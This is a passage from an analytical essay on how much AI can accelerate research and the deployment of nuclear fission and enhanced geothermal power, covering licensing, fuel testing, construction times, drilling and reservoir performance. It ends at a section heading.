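Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for an experiment to finish may gain little from a cleverer scientist. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. As an example of human constraints, he mentions nuclear power, which he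 says works but has had much less effect than it could have because of regulation or misplaced fears.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up research enormously, because several of these limits can loosen with time. AI cannot make cells grow faster, but it might find an experiment that does not require growing cells. In biology, his own field, he thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as fast. He argues this because a few people make a large share of these discoveries, often on small budgets, and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool.

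Shale drilling, which combined two old techniques, is a similar case in energy. The polysilicon shortage was the opposite case, because producers had the knowledge but lacked factories. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. His framework is more useful than his tenfold figure, which he offers for biology and which doesn't automatically apply to power plants. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people spend a lot of effort predicting how capable AI will become and almost none working out how hard particular technologies are to develop. Even with a perfect forecast of AI, we couldn't predict when fusion power will arrive without knowing how hard it is to develop.

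There is now some evidence on where research slows down when AI speeds up the thinking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. On a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, reporting on the survey in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, writes that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

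The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent keen AI users, and it relies on their own impressions. A growing backlog also isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist who has thirty ideas a year instead of three will leave more of them untested but can pick better ones to test. Still, the pattern is what the formula predicts, and people who build these systems see it too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, puts validating AI-generated ideas first among the questions that policymakers and funders face.

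Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), based on 207,000 research sessions with its AI model and interviews with scientists, allows a rough estimate of the most that AI could speed up research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If AI did all the rest instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 2.5. Anthropic's own model gives three to four, perhaps because it keeps the research budget constant, so that a laboratory can spend what it saves on more experiments. In computing and mathematics the model gives 15 to 16, but research on batteries, reactor steels or solar cells is much more like chemistry than mathematics. With the AI of 2026, the estimate for chemistry is only 1.4. All these figures are modelled and leave out much of the cost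 of equipment and materials.

When a problem consists only of calculation, the thinking is already nearly free. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without help, at about $2.30 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the human expert had made the mistake. One problem was to calculate the size of the disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. Engineers do similar calculations for turbine blades and cooling pipes.

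Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something a person can calculate. In their experience, AI agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. That may improve quickly, but the scientists' backlog has a different cause. Even an AI that chose problems very well would still have to wait for the furnace.

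### When a simulation can replace a test

Much therefore depends on how often engineers can calculate a result instead of measuring it. They can when they know the equations, can measure the inputs, and have already checked the simulation against experiments under similar conditions. The fluid on the flat plate meets all three requirements. So do many everyday questions about power plants, such as how much a beam bends under load or how air moves through a cooling tower, and engineers long ago stopped building a physical model to answer each one.

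The equations for fluid flow underground are fairly good, but the inputs are missing. Nobody can measure every crack in rock several kilometres down, and a small unknown fracture can determine where the water goes. AI makes the calculation much faster. Wen trains models on the results of conventional simulations, which can take days or weeks to calculate how fluid moves through rock. The trained model predicts the result in a fraction of a second, so a company can compare hundreds of sites or well layouts. But its predictions inherit any error in the simulations it learned from, and only drilling a well can reveal what rock is there.

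The speed gains should also be measured against good current software, because a method that is a thousand times faster than an old program may be only slightly faster than a good new one. Wen runs a company in this field and so has a commercial interest in the gains. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, published by Understanding AI, a physicist who tested AI methods for a different kind of simulation reports that their advantage usually disappeared against the best conventional software.

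Ageing is harder to simulate than flow. Metals creep, seals harden and welds corrode, often through several processes that affect each other over decades. Radiation causes further damage, so reactor fuel and the inner walls of fusion machines still need long physical tests. Engineers can speed up some ageing tests with heat. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, and at that rate a part kept 40°C above its normal temperature ages about sixteen times faster, so 20 years of wear can be tested in 15 months. This works only if the part would fail in the same way at both temperatures, so the test is worthless if the extra heat melts something that would otherwise have corroded. AI could help identify which accelerated tests are reliable, but someone would still have to run a few slow tests to confirm it.

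Rare failures cause another, purely statistical problem. Suppose a manufacturer wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 units will fail, and has no other evidence. It has to test about 3,000 units without a failure, because if the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A maker of solar panels or batteries can afford to test that many. A company that builds large reactors will never have 3,000 of them, so it has to test components separately and calculate how the whole plant behaves.

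Even where a final test is unavoidable, simulation can reduce the number of test rounds before it. If a company has ten candidate alloys and each needs two years in a test rig, testing them all on one rig takes 20 years. If simulation eliminates eight, testing the other two takes four years. With ten rigs, testing takes two years either way, so simulation saves money but no time. AI therefore shortens development most where each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where test equipment is scarce. In both cases, building more rigs and automating them may shorten development as much as better software does. But laboratory automation is still expensive, and James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Hall that it mostly covers some kinds of chemistry experiment.

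Engineers need convincing that a new design works, and so do banks, insurers and regulators. A bank may refuse to finance a new type of plant, and an insurer may refuse to cover it, until one has run for several years. A nuclear regulator can require a physical test even when the designer's simulation is accurate, because the regulator has to verify the simulation, usually by comparing its results with a test.

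## Can AI make nuclear fission quicker and cheaper to build?

Nuclear fission produces nearly 20% of American electricity, and reactors supply firm power. Engineering and paperwork take up more of the budget than in other kinds of power plant, so AI could help with a larger share of the cost. The main obstacle is time. TerraPower is building Natrium, a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in Wyoming. It is one of the first American "advanced reactors" to move beyond the design stage. The term covers designs that differ from today's large water-cooled plants in their coolant, fuel or size.

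TerraPower announced its Natrium reactor design in 2020. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*, it applied for a construction permit in March 2024 and started on the non-nuclear buildings that June. It received the permit in March 2026 and hopes to finish around 2030. The whole project would then take about ten years: three and a half for design and preparation, two for the permit, and four and a half for construction and testing. If AI had halved the time for design and licensing, the total would have fallen to about seven and a quarter years. To halve the total without shortening construction or testing, TerraPower would have had to finish design and licensing in six months.

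A new reactor goes through six steps, many of which overlap. The durations below are rough ranges:

| Step | Typical time for a new design | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3–10 years | Compare thousands of reactor layouts, check drawings against each other |
| Fuel qualification | A few years for a known fuel, 15–25 for a new one | Choose which samples to test, predict how they will behave |
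| Licensing | 1.5–4 years for the first approval | Draft documents, search past reviews, find inconsistencies |
| Supply chain | 2–5 years | Find suppliers, check quality records |
| Construction | 5–10 years | Schedule crews, help inspect welds |
| Commissioning | 6–18 months | Compare test readings with predictions |

### Prometheus

An American project called Prometheus aims to speed up nearly all of these steps. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, with three other national laboratories, four universities and more than 20 companies. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) selected it for $60 million over three years under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up research. This was the largest of 278 awards, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). DOE still had to negotiate the terms, and the money depends on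 Congress. Companies have promised more than $200 million in cash, software, computing and data.

The stated target is to halve both the time to deploy a reactor and the cost of operating it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* describes software that links a reactor's design, licensing and construction records. If an engineer changed a valve, for example, the software could find every calculation and licence document affected. That could prevent some of the rework that made American reactors so expensive.

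The team has built and validated a prototype and plans to release the full version in March 2027, so there is no evidence yet that Prometheus can halve anything. The team has promised to document performance on each task without AI before claiming an improvement, and to publish its data so that others can check it. If it does both, Prometheus could provide much better evidence than the industry has now.

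### What AI has sped up so far

The clearest result comes from licensing documents. In a DOE test, a tool from the start-up Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day. DOE says a team would normally need four to six weeks (Nuclear News, *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). The tool followed instructions that experts had prepared for each step, and it retrieved and cited passages from existing safety documents. An expert who reviewed the chapter judged it about as good as a normal first draft.

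However, specialists had already written the safety analyses that the tool drew on. The tool also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges. For example, a coolant might normally run at 500°C but be safe up to 650°C. A licence that confused the two could force needless shutdowns or let the reactor run too hot. DOE helped to run the test and supplied the human comparison, so the measurement isn't independent.

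Writing the application is also only part of the work of getting a reactor approved. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million working hours (about 1,000 years of full-time work) on its application for design approval. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the cost to exchanges between NuScale and its regulator, and to design changes during the review. For example, when NuScale redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system, both sides had to redo a lot of work.

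Dave and colleagues propose that the company's AI and the regulator's AI exchange questions and evidence directly, while people make the important safety decisions. They estimate that this would cut a 42-month review to 15 months and its cost from $89 million to $21–44 million. If each side used AI separately, the review would take 21 months. They based these projections on 1,236 regulatory documents and built a working pilot, but nobody has put a real reactor through the whole process.

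The fastest-spreading use of AI in nuclear power has been searching the records of existing plants. Atomic Canyon, a start-up, installed a search tool at California's Diablo Canyon plant in late 2024 and launched a version for the whole industry in August 2026. Operators of nearly all 94 American reactors have been offered AI tools this year and have accepted them at most of the reactors, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). At Diablo Canyon, the tool reportedly cut the time to retrieve documents for one valve investigation from 180 days to 40.

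There is little independent evidence of the benefits. The Markup (2025) reported on the Diablo Canyon tool before the plant had finished introducing it. Martin and Tylecote (2026) acknowledge in *AI in nuclear operations* that utilities have had mixed results, even though it is a sponsored article, which would normally be expected to be positive. There is even less evidence for reactor design than for records.

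### Why fuel takes years to test

Splitting uranium atoms produces gases that build up inside the fuel and make it swell or crack. Radiation also makes the surrounding metal brittle. Fuel usually stays in a power reactor for three to six years, so engineers keep samples in a test reactor until they have similar damage. The samples are then so radioactive that technicians have to let them cool for months and cut them open with remote-controlled arms behind thick shielding. They also heat some samples to the temperatures of a severe accident to see what leaks out.

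The main American programme for TRISO fuel shows how long it can take to test nuclear fuel. TRISO consists of uranium grains about the size of poppy seeds, each inside several layers of carbon and ceramic. DOE began the programme in 2002, the first irradiation ran from 2006 to 2009, and the last ended in 2020, even though German engineers had already made good versions of TRISO in the 1980s. The first test contained about 300,000 particles and none failed, so the researchers could be 95% sure that the failure rate in those conditions was below about one in 100,000.

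Modelling has helped researchers to choose better samples and design faster tests. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, has tested unusually thin fuel pins. A pin's centre is hotter than its surface by an amount that depends on its size:

temperature difference = heat per unit volume × radius² ÷ (4 × thermal conductivity)

If engineers halve a fuel sample's radius, they can quadruple the heat per unit volume without increasing the temperature difference across it. The sample then uses up its uranium four times as fast, so six years' worth of uranium use takes 18 months. But a faster test can miss corrosion and other slow changes, so researchers still need some full-length tests. AI can reduce the number of long tests, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, expects irradiation data for a new fuel.

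Companies save the most time by using a fuel that somebody else has already tested, but they still need someone to make it. Many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, compared with less than 5% in ordinary reactors. Russia was the only commercial supplier of this fuel when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. TerraPower then postponed its Natrium reactor by at least two years because it had no other source, about as long as it waited for a construction permit. Suppliers have started to respond. Antares, which builds very small reactors, has a multi-year contract with the fuel maker BWX Technologies (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*).

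### Licensing in late 2026

American licensing is already much faster than its reputation suggests. An executive order of May 2025 limited reviews of new reactors to 18 months. The NRC had expected to spend 27 months on TerraPower's Natrium reactor, but it finished the safety evaluation in about 18. The full wait was longer, because the NRC took two months to accept the application and another three passed between the safety evaluation and the permit. TerraPower had also spent years in discussions with the NRC before it applied, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

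By March 2026, the NRC had completed seven reviews of advanced reactor designs, all on schedule or early, according to an official cited in Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). In June, its staff recommended a permit for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, about six months before the review was due to end. These reviews are for construction permits, which require only a preliminary design. The companies also need permission to operate the reactors, but the NRC can review most of that application during construction.

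The rules have changed quickly too. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, an optional set of rules for advanced reactors that relies more on estimates of risk and less on requirements written for water-cooled plants. In October it changed how it hears public challenges to a licence. Hearings used to start only after NRC staff had finished their technical review, and they often took years. They will now run alongside the review, and most should take about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC has also proposed a much broader revision, which runs to 553 pages, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

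NRC staff also use an AI tool, SimplifAI, to help review requests to raise the output of existing reactors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) explains that the tool works from selected documents and prepared prompts so that reviewers can trace its answers. In June 2026 the agency's deputy chief AI officer said that AI was shortening reviews, as reported by Graham (2026) under the headline *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from AI, because the deadlines, the hearings and the companies' preparation changed at about the same time. Natrium's safety review took 18 months, already shorter than the 21 months that Dave and colleagues projected with separate AI systems, although their baseline may have covered a more detailed design.

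Making applications cheaper to draft could lengthen the queue if the NRC then receives more than its staff can handle. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, notes that the NRC expects a large increase in applications and needs to better assess its workforce requirements. In 2023, the NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone.

### The four reactors of July 2026

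In May 2025, the president also set a deadline of 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary, for three new reactors to reach criticality, and four met it. Antares was first, on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and, on 4 July, Aalo Atomics. Antares, Valar and Aalo took part in DOE's Reactor Pilot Program, while Deployable used a related scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. A fifth reactor, built by Oklo in Texas, reached criticality in August.

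Criticality means that a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new splits that each split causes, so after n generations:

splits per generation = starting number × kⁿ

If k is 0.99, the number of neutrons falls to about one in 23,000 of the original after 1,000 generations, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate, which can be extremely low. Most of these demonstrations were "zero-power" tests, which produce almost no heat. They confirm that engineers calculated the behaviour of the neutrons correctly, but Enrico Fermi's team did the same in Chicago in 1942 with a pile of uranium and graphite that took a few weeks to build.

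The tests are much weaker evidence that a reactor can remove heat safely, drive a generator or run for years without damaging its fuel. Valar reported 10 kilowatts of heat, about as much as four electric kettles. Aalo's speed was still impressive. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that the company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. That is far quicker than a large plant, and it shows that a small company can quickly obtain fuel, build a reactor core and satisfy a safety authority.

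The companies could move this fast partly because they didn't need an NRC licence. DOE has its own authority to approve test reactors, and its staff reviewed each company's safety analysis. A company that wants to sell power will normally still need an NRC licence. Under a rule finalised in October 2026, it can use data from its DOE tests in its application, but it has to explain any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

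*The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future* (Luongo, 2026) argues that all four are years from deployment and that only Antares has an identified customer, a military base in Texas. Antares hopes to have units in the field by the end of 2028. Aalo plans to power some AI computing in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). Providing one gigawatt would take at least 1,000 Antares units or 20 of Aalo's planned 50-megawatt plants. Small reactors could become cheaper, as solar panels did, but only if companies can make hundreds of nearly identical ones.

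### Does faster review weaken safety?

Critics think the government is putting speed first. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of rushing Natrium's safety evaluation to meet the president's schedule. Natrium is the first American commercial power reactor approved with "functional containment", which uses several barriers to hold in radioactive material instead of one airtight building around the reactor.

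The NRC replies that it is changing its procedures but keeping its safety standards. This is convincing for hearings, because holding them during the technical review saves time without removing any checks. It is less convincing for a November 2026 rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts. In 2020 the committee warned that water with too little neutron-absorbing boron could flow into NuScale's reactor core after some accidents and restart the chain reaction, and NuScale changed its design.

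Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) explains that the committee will still examine first-of-a-kind designs and important safety issues, so it would probably still catch a problem like NuScale's. The greater risk is that a later version of an approved reactor includes a change that looks minor but affects safety. With the pilot reactors, the concern is that DOE both promoted the July deadline and decided whether the reactors were safe enough to meet it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A zero-power test poses little danger, but the danger would grow if DOE authorised larger reactors in the same way.

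AI could make reviews safer or less safe, depending partly on whether the applicant's AI and the regulator's AI miss the same errors. If each misses one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both. If both use the same model and it misses the same errors each time, one in ten gets through. The NRC describes its tools as support for its staff and not as a substitute for their judgement, but that will protect the public only if the staff have time to question the AI's findings.

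### How long construction takes

Once a company has permission to build, national differences are enormous. These times run from the first concrete for the reactor to commercial operation:

| Reactor | Country | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | 2019–2025 | 5.2 |
| Sanmen 1 | China | 2009–2018 | 9.4 |
| Shin Kori 1 | South Korea | 2006–2011 | 4.7 |
| Shin Hanul 2 | South Korea | 2013–2024 | 10.8 |
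| Vogtle 3 | United States | 2013–2023 | 10.4 |
| Vogtle 4 | United States | 2013–2024 | 10.4 |

Sanmen 1 and the two Vogtle reactors are all AP1000s, the Westinghouse design with the thick steel containment. Sanmen 1 was the first AP1000 built, and it took China almost as long as the Vogtle reactors took the United States. Zhangzhou 1 uses a Chinese design that crews had built before. China has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022, so suppliers and workers can move from one project to the next.

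South Korea's nuclear industry used to finish reactors in under five years, but its projects slowed even though it still knew how to build them. Inspectors discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates, and one project had to replace cables that failed their tests. Safety reviews after the Fukushima accident in Japan and a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power added to the delays. AI might have spotted the forged certificates sooner, but it could not have settled the political dispute over nuclear power.

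If American builders could match Zhangzhou 1, they would save about five years compared with Vogtle, far more than an instant NRC review of Natrium could save. AI could help by keeping a complete record of the first plant and using it to plan the second. In October 2026 the NRC renewed its approval of the AP1000 and incorporated lessons from Vogtle, which should spare the next builder some repeated reviews. But crews can't get faster at building identical plants until somebody orders a series of them. For now, higher electricity prices can bring almost no output from new large American reactors within five years.

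Upgrading existing reactors can add power sooner than building new ones. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power from upgrades to 11 reactors that Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, owns or runs. According to *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026), new turbines, steam generators and controls will add 890 megawatts before the end of 2032. Google's AI is supposed to speed up the planning, but Google sells the software and has not yet shown how much time it saves. The Department of Energy wants such upgrades and the reopening of closed reactors to provide 5 gigawatts by 2030, about 5% of the country's nuclear capacity. Upgrades can add only a limited amount of power to each reactor, and few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

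## Can AI open up enhanced geothermal power?

Enhanced geothermal plants also supply firm power, and companies can build them in blocks of tens of megawatts. Each block needs several similar wells, so developers can learn from repetition, as shale drillers did. Nobody yet knows how long the plants' artificial reservoirs stay hot, and finding out will take years of operation.

### From hot rock to electricity

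An ordinary geothermal plant needs hot rock, water and natural cracks in the same place. Places such as Iceland, Kenya and parts of California have all three, but ordinary plants supply only about 3.8 gigawatts in the United States. Enhanced geothermal developers look for hot rock and crack it themselves.

Fervo Energy, the Houston company that leads the field, described its design in the prospectus for its May 2026 share sale. Crews use methods from shale oil and gas drilling to drill two parallel wells, each about 9,000 feet deep with a 5,000-foot horizontal section, and to fracture the rock between them. Water pumped down one well heats up as it passes through the cracks and returns through the other. At the surface, the hot water boils a second fluid with a lower boiling point, whose vapour drives a turbine. The cooled water then goes back underground.

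The power from a production well is roughly:

electrical output = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature drop × efficiency

Suppose a plant takes in 60 kilograms of water a second at 200°C and discharges it at 80°C. Each kilogram releases about 4.3 kilojoules per degree of cooling, so the plant gets 31 megawatts of heat. At 15% efficiency, it produces 4.6 megawatts of electricity, and the pumps use some of that. If the water arrives 10°C cooler, the plant gets 8% less heat and converts it less efficiently, so output falls by about 12%.

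Rock gets hotter with depth everywhere, typically by 25 to 30°C per kilometre. At 13,000 feet, the deepest that Fervo currently considers worthwhile, a typical site would reach about 110 to 130°C, but Fervo wants at least 150°C. At Cape Station, its site in Utah, the rock reaches about 200°C at 9,000 feet. The method could therefore work in much of the western United States with today's equipment, but most eastern sites would need deeper and more expensive wells.

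### Faster drilling

Engineers tested much of the drilling method at Utah FORGE, a government-funded field laboratory next to Cape Station. In the winter of 2020–21, a crew there drilled an injection well of about 11,000 feet in roughly two months. A matching production well followed in 2023. FORGE's crews also stopped to collect rock samples and test instruments, so their times and costs are a poor guide to commercial drilling.

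Fervo Energy (2026) published these figures for its three well designs:

| Well | Total length (feet) | Sideways section (feet) | Rock temperature | Days to drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First well at Project Red, Nevada, 2022 | 11,220 | 3,250 | 177°C | 70 |
| Fastest well in Cape Station's first phase, by early 2024 | about 14,500 (average for the phase) | 5,000 | 204°C | 21 |
| Sawtooth 7, Cape Station's second phase, 2026 | 19,448 | 7,500 | 238°C | 21 |

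The crew at Sawtooth 7 drilled more than 900 feet a day, compared with 160 at the first well. But the two Cape Station times are records, and the average well took longer.

Fervo Energy (2024) reported that drilling costs also fell, from $9.4 million to $4.8 million per well, over the first four horizontal wells at Cape Station. That is a learning rate of almost 30%, higher than for solar panels. But four wells are far too few to establish a trend, and a crew's first wells usually include mistakes that are easy to avoid later. *The reservoir will always have its final say*, a critical essay in the geoscience magazine GeoExpro, adds that Fervo compares its wells only with its own earlier ones, and estimates that they still cost much more per megawatt than most conventional geothermal wells.

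Faster drilling also saves less than these figures suggest. Fervo plans eight to ten wells for each 50-megawatt block. At $4.8 million each, drilling would cost $800 to $1,000 per kilowatt, less than a fifth of the $5,500 the company expects for its second phase. Even if the longer new wells cost 50% more, drilling would make up only about a quarter of the total. The rest goes to fracturing, pipes, pumps and the power plant. Cutting drilling costs by another 30% would therefore make the project only 5 to 8% cheaper. Getting more power from each well would save more, because the company would have fewer wells to drill, fracture and connect.

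### Cape Station in late 2026

Fervo Energy broke ground at Cape Station in June 2023. The first block began sending power to the grid on 24 September 2026 and entered commercial operation six days later, with a net output of 33 megawatts, according to the company. Fervo built this block's power plant in 23 months and thinks it can build later ones in 18. The full lead time was much longer. Fervo took more than three years to get from breaking ground to first power, and leasing and early permits came before that.

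Two more blocks should bring the total to about 100 megawatts by January 2027, and Fervo plans to add another 400 megawatts in 2028. In *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, Barnard (2026) finds in federal records that the plant delivered 726 megawatt-hours in September. That is an average of 4 to 5 megawatts over its first week. Output is normally low while engineers are starting up a plant, so the September data can't show whether the wells can sustain 33 megawatts.

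The first phase cost about $7,000 per kilowatt. Fervo expects the second to cost $5,500 and eventually wants to reach $3,000. If investors recover the money over 30 years at 8% interest and the plant runs 90% of the time, those figures correspond to about $79, $62 and $34 per megawatt-hour, before running costs and replacement wells. The consultancy Rystad, which Fervo cites in its prospectus, puts the selling price of clean firm power at $100 to $130 per megawatt-hour. Even the first phase could make money at that price if the wells keep producing.

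### What AI has contributed

AI has had its most visible success in finding natural reservoirs with no hot springs or steam at the surface. Zanskar, a company in Salt Lake City, trains models on geological maps, temperature readings and other survey data to choose where to drill. In December 2025 it announced a discovery in western Nevada called Big Blind, where test wells found temperatures of about 120°C at around 2,700 feet. The company called it the first commercial find of its kind in more than 30 years. Zanskar has not published a success rate that includes its failures, so outsiders can't compare its method with ordinary exploration. Big Blind has natural cracks, so it adds to conventional rather than enhanced geothermal supply. Enhanced geothermal companies have less need to search, because large areas of hot rock are already known.

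Fast models of underground flow could help more with well layout. Wen describes models that forecast the long-term performance of geothermal wells, but her main example is a website, with about 200 users a month, for planning underground carbon dioxide storage. She says such tools still need scaling up for industrial use, and she gives no measured gain for geothermal power. In June 2026 Fervo Energy announced a "digital twin", a computer model of a geothermal development that engineers update as they collect data. Fervo built it with a national laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA but has not published a measured benefit.

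Drilling software can adjust the weight on the drill bit, the bit's speed and the flow of fluid around it. Fervo says it uses AI to predict drilling conditions and improve its designs, and that its drilling times fell by about 75% between 2022 and 2025. But crews also gained experience and changed their equipment over that period, and Fervo has not separated out AI's contribution. At FORGE, much of the improvement came from tougher diamond bits and from engineers repeatedly finding and fixing whatever was slowing the bit. To measure what AI adds, a company could drill neighbouring wells with and without it, using the same crew and bits.

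Fracture design may matter most, because the water needs to spread evenly through the rock. Heat reaches each crack slowly from the surrounding rock. For a crack far enough from its neighbours, the time before the water cools by a given amount follows a simple rule:

time before cooling ∝ (crack area ÷ water flow)²

Suppose 20 equal cracks should each carry 5% of the water, but one carries 20%. The flow through that crack is four times too high, so it cools 16 times sooner, and its cold water mixes with hot water from the others. Fibre-optic cables in Fervo's wells measure temperature and other conditions along their length. They have collected more than 500 terabytes of data, which Fervo uses AI to interpret. If this analysis shows which fracturing methods spread the flow evenly, each well could produce more power for longer, but Fervo has not published a separate figure for this gain.

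A test at Cape Station shows how hard it is to validate a fracture model. Fervo and a consultant wrote that the flow there fell within the range their model had predicted. The GeoExpro essay objects that the model assumed two injection wells for every three production wells, while the field test used two injection wells and one production well. If so, the match between predicted and measured flow doesn't show that the planned layout will work.

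### What only time can reveal

Fervo's 30-day test at Cape Station in 2024 reached a peak flow of 107 kilograms a second, enough for more than 10 megawatts, according to Fervo Energy (2024). The GeoExpro essay points out that the published flow graph stops after 24 hours, when the flow was still falling. It estimates that the three wells could supply about 6 megawatts after subtracting the power used for pumping, or 2 megawatts per well, while Fervo's plan needs 5 to 6 per well. The new plant's output over time will provide a much better test.

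Other enhanced geothermal sites have run for longer, but none for anything close to the 30 years, or about 11,000 days, that a commercial plant should last:

| Site | Longest run or test | Share of water lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Station, before the plant opened | 30 days | Plan assumes under 1% |
| Utah FORGE | 90 days planned from mid-2026, possibly 120 | Being measured |
| Sage Geosystems, Texas (mainly for energy storage) | More than 120 days | Under 10% |
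| Project Red, Nevada | 614 days | About 30% |

Project Red, Fervo's pilot project, shows why the length of a test matters. Its well peaked at 3.5 megawatts in 2023, but averaged only 1.4 megawatts over 614 days, after subtracting the power used by equipment at the site. GeoExpro's *Has enhanced geothermal been proven at scale?* notes that the water cooled by 1.4°C in the last 100 days. That is about 5°C a year, compared with roughly 0.8°C at most pumped geothermal projects in Nevada. If the 200°C well in the earlier example cooled by 5°C a year, it would lose more than half its output in ten years.

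Cape Station may do much better. Fervo put Project Red's short wells close together to learn quickly, and it expected some cooling. State records that Barnard examined show the water at 173°C in November 2025, 167°C in May 2026, 117°C in June and 158°C in July. He warns that changes in how Fervo ran the wells make the pattern hard to interpret. At Hijiori in Japan, an earlier experimental reservoir cooled from 163°C to about 100°C in less than two years. Fervo can drill replacement wells if a reservoir cools, so early cooling would raise the cost of power but would not necessarily close the plant.

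Water loss could limit growth sooner. A 100-megawatt plant might inject around 1,500 kilograms of water a second. If it lost 30% of that, it would need about 14 million tonnes of replacement water a year in a desert, compared with about half a million if it lost 1%. Robinson calculates in *Test of Time* that Fervo must keep losses below 1% to build 2 gigawatts at Cape Station within its water permit. No commercial enhanced geothermal plant has kept losses that low. FORGE's longer test should provide independent evidence, although its rock and wells differ from Fervo's.

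In October 2026, the investment firm Morpheus Research claimed that Cape Station was bound to fail, citing cooling, water loss and trouble getting access to power lines. Heatmap's *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026) explains that Morpheus profits if Fervo's shares fall. Fervo's own data show cooling and water loss at Project Red, but these problems don't establish that Cape Station will fail. Fervo had also told investors in August that it might have to reduce output temporarily in 2027 because of constraints on its transmission partners.

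Injecting water can also cause earthquakes by making it easier for existing faults to slip. A geothermal project in Basel, Switzerland, caused a magnitude 3.4 earthquake in 2006 and never opened. In Pohang, South Korea, an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 injured dozens of people in 2017. Developers now reduce or stop pumping if small earthquakes exceed agreed limits. AI can detect and locate those small earthquakes faster, but the largest one at Pohang came roughly two months after crews last injected water. Choosing remote sites away from large faults is a more dependable precaution.

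### Leases and permits

The federal government owns much of the best land for geothermal power in the western states, and the Bureau of Land Management auctions the right to develop it. Fervo acquired its land for an average of about $4 an acre, mostly between 2019 and 2021. By 2025, the highest bids had reached $344 an acre in Utah and $410 in Nevada. These prices look like the start of a scarcity rent, but it is still tiny. Fervo's estimates imply that its more developed sites need about 8 acres per megawatt, so even $410 an acre adds only about $3 per kilowatt to a project that costs thousands of dollars per kilowatt.

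Permits have mattered more than land prices. Developers on federal land could face up to six environmental reviews between leasing and operation, and the process could take seven to ten years. In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau exempted some exploration and test drilling from full review, somewhat as Congress had done for oil and gas wells in 2005. The Interior Department also introduced emergency procedures in 2025 intended to complete shorter reviews in 14 days. These changes help most at new sites, where a company has to drill test wells before it knows whether to build. Developers also need state permission to use and inject water. AI could prepare those applications faster, but it wouldn't increase the amount of water available in a basin.

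### How fast could it grow?

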